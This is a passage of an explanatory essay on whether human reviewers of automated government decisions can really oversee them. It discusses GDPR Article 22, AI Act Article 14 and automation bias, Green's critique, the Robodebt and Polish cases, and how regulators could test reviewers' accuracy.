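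Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of housing benefit would have such effects, so whether the rule covers it depends largely on whether the reviewer was sufficiently involved in the decision. European data protection authorities have said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

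In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated if the final result depends decisively on the machine's output, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Their paper, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, concludes that an organisation could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

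Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that reviewers aren't really checking its decisions. But if 95% of the software's refusals are justified, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them. To distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything, an authority would need to know how each handles the unjustified 5%.

### Rules outside the EU

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws and guidance documents from many countries. Green found that 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

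Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa banned solely automated decisions by default, much as Article 22 does. Brazil and Uganda allowed them but gave the people affected some protections. Canada required a human to make the final decision when a federal system was likely to have a high impact, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that used facial recognition. These rules date from 2022 or earlier, so some may have changed.

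The calls for meaningful oversight included no standard for judging it. The British guidance described earlier comes closer to providing one, because organisations following it should set a target accuracy.

### The abilities these rules assume

Each item in Article 14 assumes something about the reviewer's mind that an office could test.

| What Article 14 expects | What the reviewer needs | How an office could test it |
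|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | The ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, and to notice when errors become more common | Detection and false-alarm rates, and a batch in which the software gets worse |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Insight into an influence that people often don't notice | Detection rates with the software's decision shown and hidden |
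| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge of what a score or explanation leaves out | Questions about the output, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer |
| Override or disregard the output | Enough confidence to disagree, and good judgement about when to | The share of wrong decisions she overrides and of right ones she leaves alone |
| Stop the system | The ability to recognise a widespread failure, and the willingness to act | A rehearsal with a simulated failure |

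Article 14 sets no standard for how well reviewers must perform, such as a minimum detection rate, a limit on false alarms, or a calibration requirement. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border authorities, and it doesn't specify how accurate the two people must be.

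A single pass mark would not suit every use, because a missed tumour and a missed benefit error do different amounts of harm. Article 14 therefore requires oversight in proportion to the risk. Technical standards could set figures for particular uses, and a developer who follows official standards is legally presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

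### Awareness of automation bias without less of it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires developers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but doesn't expressly require anyone to reduce it. A developer might therefore consider a paragraph in the manual enough to comply.

Awareness is a weak remedy. In the tissue-picture experiments, a warning reduced the harm from a faulty AI but didn't remove it.

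The explicit duty also falls on the developer, who controls the screen and the instructions, even though the office controls many of the causes, including workload, training and time per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving the office a matching duty, a plausible but uncertain reading. The 2026 amendment softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

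One could argue that Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, so a notice that changes nobody's behaviour isn't enough. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading but see two obstacles to enforcing it.

A single decision rarely proves automation bias, because a reviewer can approve a wrong refusal for many reasons. Courts are expected to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as those showing how quickly reviewers approved files.

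The other obstacle is that people may disagree about the right answer. Suppose a developer of hiring software treats its results as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the process fair because, with so few candidates, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court might not adopt the developer's standard either, since EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds.

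Because the law names only automation bias, it may also encourage developers to make reviewers too ready to object, which would give the office more false alarms. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment went wrong by abandoning sound judgements of their own, so a rule about overseers' psychology should cover too little self-confidence as well as too much trust in the machine.

### What organisations assume about reviewers

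A reviewer can have all the abilities in the table and still be unable to use them. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper describes 12 flawed assumptions about oversight and offers practical advice but does not interpret the law.

Some of the assumptions concern the technology, for instance that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. A benefits system may detect that an applicant's records conflict and still refuse the claim, unless someone has built in a way to refer it to a person. Others concern how people and machines work together, for instance that combining them always gives better results, or that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. The rest concern the reviewers, who are assumed to know what to do, be able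 to do it, and want to.

Two of the paper's cases closely resemble the benefits office. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Australia's Robodebt system compared the income welfare recipients had declared with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices between 2016 and 2019, but they had targets for the number issued, and many let notices through without reviewing them properly.

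Both cases show why a test in a quiet room, with no backlog or fear of displeasing a manager, could overstate how well reviewers perform at work, though neither shows how many errors the same people would have caught with more time and authority.

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and protecting them from reprisals when they override the system. Where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. It also recommends that systems display a confidence score. As the logic-puzzle experiment showed, this helps only if wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than right ones.

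### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Green thinks that the problem goes deeper than poor implementation. The argument runs as follows.

1. Governments want to use algorithms that make errors, treat groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances.
2. The rules allow this on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
3. The condition protects the public only if people can recognise and correct the algorithm's failures.
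4. Most research suggests that they can't do so reliably.
5. The failures therefore continue, but the presence of a reviewer makes the system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame.

For the fourth step, Green cites automation bias and evidence that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

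In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that a judge's discretion is not enough protection if it does.

Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

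The evidence in the fourth step better supports calling reviewers unreliable than useless. Dora catches half the unjustified refusals, and the reviewers of debt claims became more accurate with a suitable assistant. But the argument holds even if reviewers are useful. Suppose the office would reject software with a 10% error rate if nobody checked its refusals, but accepts it because reviewers will check them. If they catch half the errors, 50 unjustified refusals in every 1,000 still reach households. Software with a 5% error rate would do no more harm without any review.

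Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green found no existing policy that required such an experiment before deployment. The proposal doesn't call for removing the reviewers and leaving the software to decide.

### Conditions for effective oversight

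In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that the evidence is mixed but note that people have caught machines' errors in some settings. They argue that a person can reduce risks effectively if she meets four conditions.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked it. She also needs enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what to do about it, which philosophers call epistemic access. The birthplace file doesn't give her that knowledge. Finally, she needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. Robodebt's targets worked against such intentions.

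The conditions help identify why a review process failed and what to repair. They don't show that a particular process works, because Sterz and colleagues ask for "sufficient" power and knowledge without giving a threshold. The conditions allow for a reviewer who is unsure or even ignorant about some things, provided she knows enough to reduce the risk. Green doubts that reviewers know enough to do this, so an office still has to test whether its own reviewers do.

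In an earlier article on institutionalised distrust, Laux answers Green in a different way. Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail, and borrows safeguards that democracies use against fallible officials, such as requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms and making decisions collectively. These safeguards would catch some failures that individual reviewers don't notice in themselves, but two reviewers who confidently make the same mistake will still agree on it.

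Neither reply removes the need for the evidence Green asks for.

### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has been told about automation bias and has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. The other way is to have reviewers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors and override its decisions when they should.

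An auditor could complete a short checklist in an afternoon, but the colleague who approves every refusal could pass all three items. In practice, the evidence can be even weaker. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight.

A longer list isn't necessarily better, because there is no natural end to the requirements one could add about skills, breaks or working hours.

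Testing takes far more work. If ten reviewers check 50 different files each, at 15 minutes a file, they spend 125 hours. If three senior caseworkers also rework all 500 files to produce the answer key, they spend another 375 hours. Giving each file to two reviewers would halve the work on the key, but the results would depend more on individual files. The office also needs someone who can design the test and analyse the results, and it may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. For a small organisation, this could cost more than the software saves.

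A developer could reduce the cost by supplying all its customers with the same files and answers, and each office could add some of its own. The developer would have to replace the shared files regularly, or reviewers would learn them.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing only when a checklist gives an unclear result. The colleague who approves everything could then go untested, because her checklist result is clear. It seems better to use the checklist to find offices that are bound to fail, such as those whose reviewers have no authority to override, and to test the rest. The size of the test could depend on how much harm a missed error does.

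### What a regulator would need in a test report

A regulator can rely on a test only if the report rules out the easier ways of getting a good result.

| What the report should contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The software version, the kinds of decision and the test dates | The results describe a system that the office no longer uses |
| How the office chose the reviewers, and who didn't take part | Only the best reviewers took the test |
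| The time per file, the screen and the explanations, compared with normal work | Reviewers had conditions that they never have on an ordinary day |
| How experts made the answer key, where they disagreed, and which errors the test left out | A high score covers only simple arithmetic mistakes |
| The share of unjustified decisions in the test and at work | Readers apply the test's accuracy to a workload where it doesn't hold |
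| Detection and false-alarm rates with their ranges, separately for wrong outcomes and wrong grounds | High overall accuracy hides a large number of misses |
| Detection rates with the software's decision shown and hidden | Nobody can tell how far the software influences reviewers |
| Calibration for approvals and flags separately, and the share of confident approvals that were wrong | The office trusts high ratings that don't deserve it |
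| Pass marks set before the test, and what the office did after any failure | The office chooses a standard that it has already met |

The last row matters because, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The regulator should also receive the individual verdicts, without names, so that it can recalculate the results.

Suppose the office sets a minimum detection rate of 70%, and its reviewers catch 75 of 100 unjustified refusals. The office has not yet shown that it meets its standard, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 82%. If the reviewers caught 300 of 400, the range would be about 71% to 79%, which would be enough to show that the office meets it. The report should say in advance whether passing requires only a score above 70% or good evidence that the true rate is above 70%.

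Testing reviewers on single files cannot show that they would catch discrimination like that in the birthplace file. The report has to state this limit, and the regulator should ask for a separate comparison of results between groups.

### Why a signed statement of confidence isn't enough

An office might prefer to have reviewers sign each file with a statement such as "I have checked this decision and am 95% confident that it is correct." The signature shows who made the decision, and auditors can later compare the stated confidence with the right answers. Without that comparison, the statement is weak evidence, even if the reviewer is honest.

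When errors are rare, the colleague who approves every refusal is right more often than Carla, who catches most of the unjustified ones. If both were perfectly calibrated, the colleague would express more confidence than Carla in their signed statements. A regulator who compared only those statements would therefore prefer the colleague, who never catches an error.

Requiring signatures could also make the ratings less honest. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for mistakes she signed for may flag more files to protect herself. If her manager questions every low rating, she may write "95%" regardless of what she believes. After a wrong refusal, the software's owners can use her signature to blame her, making her the scapegoat that Green warns about.
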